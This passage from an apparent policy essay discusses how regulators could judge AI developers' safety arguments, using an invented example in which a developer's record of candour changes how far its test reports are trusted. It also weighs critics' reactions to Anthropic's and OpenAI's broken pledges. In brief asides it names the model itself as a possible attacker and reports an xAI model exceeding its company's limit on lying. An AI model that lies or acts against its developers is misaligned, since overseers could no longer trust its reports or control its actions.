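- If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known type of biological or chemical weapon, the developer must make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe.
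- If it could significantly help moderately resourced teams with expert support to make weapons that might do far more damage than COVID-19 did, the argument must cover those teams too.
- If it could do the work of a large team of leading AI researchers, the argument must also cover attackers backed by the most powerful states, the developer's own employees and the model itself.

Anthropic thinks third parties should decide which developers have to make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. This would remove the main unfairness in judging companies by their pledges, because a developer couldn't lower its own standard by promising less. It would also answer Anthropic's complaint that careful companies fall behind their competitors, since all developers with equally dangerous models would face the same requirement.

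Outsiders can't see all of the danger. Even with full access to its models, Anthropic couldn't tell whether they had crossed its biological threshold. A regulator would know less, especially about unreleased models, and would often have to rely on the company's account of its own tests. Karnofsky describes pressure to find models harmless, which is a good reason to treat that account carefully. A developer's record of keeping its word is therefore evidence of how far to believe its account.

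Suppose that one in five models of a certain kind is dangerous, and that a regulator will allow a release only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 5 percent. A candid developer's tests miss one dangerous model in ten. An evasive developer reports half of its dangerous models as safe, because it also plays down bad results. Both developers report all their safe models as safe.

After a clean report from the candid developer, the chance that its model is dangerous is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.8), or about 2.4 percent. For the evasive developer it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11 percent. The regulator should therefore let the candid developer go ahead and ask the evasive one for more evidence, even though the limit and the reports are the same. A third developer that has never promised anything has no record to judge. If it is equally likely to be candid or evasive, its clean report leaves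 a risk of about 7 percent, so it also has to provide more evidence.

A developer's record matters less when outsiders can inspect more. Suppose that independent testers catch nine in ten of the dangerous models that each developer reports as safe. The risk then falls to about 0.2 percent for the candid developer and 1.2 percent for the evasive one, and both pass.

These figures are invented, but the example shows that the two views are more compatible than they seem. Every company can face the same limit, based on the danger, while its record affects how much proof it has to give. But the record has to be relevant. xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying, which is good evidence of how it will apply its next limit. OpenAI failed to supply its alignment researchers with chips, but that is much weaker evidence that it would hide the results of a biological test.

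A standard based on danger also needs a competent enforcer. Gallagher points to accounting, where an independent board writes the rules for company accounts and a federal regulator oversees the board, so companies don't write the rules that their auditors apply. No such body exists for AI, and the White House proposed in March 2026 to override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent checks. Until that changes, outsiders will have to rely on developers' records more than they would like.

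### Whether critics judged Anthropic the same way

If a record of broken pledges counts against OpenAI, it should count against Anthropic too. Many critics applied this argument to Anthropic in 2026. Mowshowitz wrote that the company was right to admit it had broken promises people relied on, but that breaking them made future coordination harder. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wanted to hold the company accountable for making the promise. Yudkowsky said he had never believed the promise.

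Some of them also stopped giving Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. When Thomas wrote that Anthropic was now "committed" to reporting on its internal models, Habryka objected to the word and suggested "intending." Critics treat OpenAI's newer promises the same way, which suggests that they respond harshly to broken pledges by any developer and don't simply dislike OpenAI.

One reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its safety promises than they punished OpenAI for "laughing at the idea of safety." OpenAI's defenders make almost the same complaint when they compare the company with Meta. Anyone persuaded by the complaint about Anthropic's treatment should also take the one about OpenAI's seriously.

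Some responses to the revision were lenient. Williams and Freund disliked it at first but became more positive as they studied it, because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise nobody would follow. That view is reasonable, but a critic who accepts it should also accept that OpenAI may have been right to raise outside capital in 2019, when it openly explained that donations would not be enough. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad, and OpenAI could ask for the same treatment.

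Personal ties are another reason to suspect that some critics go easier on Anthropic. Karnofsky says impartial outside reviewers are hard to find partly because many Anthropic employees belong socially to the AI safety community and could become major donors to its nonprofits. People may find it harder to condemn a company when their friends work there and their salaries may one day depend on donations from its staff.

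Mowshowitz's collection of reactions can't show how common either attitude is, because he chose whom to quote. Critics can check their consistency by asking what they would have said if OpenAI had published Anthropic's February announcement word for word.
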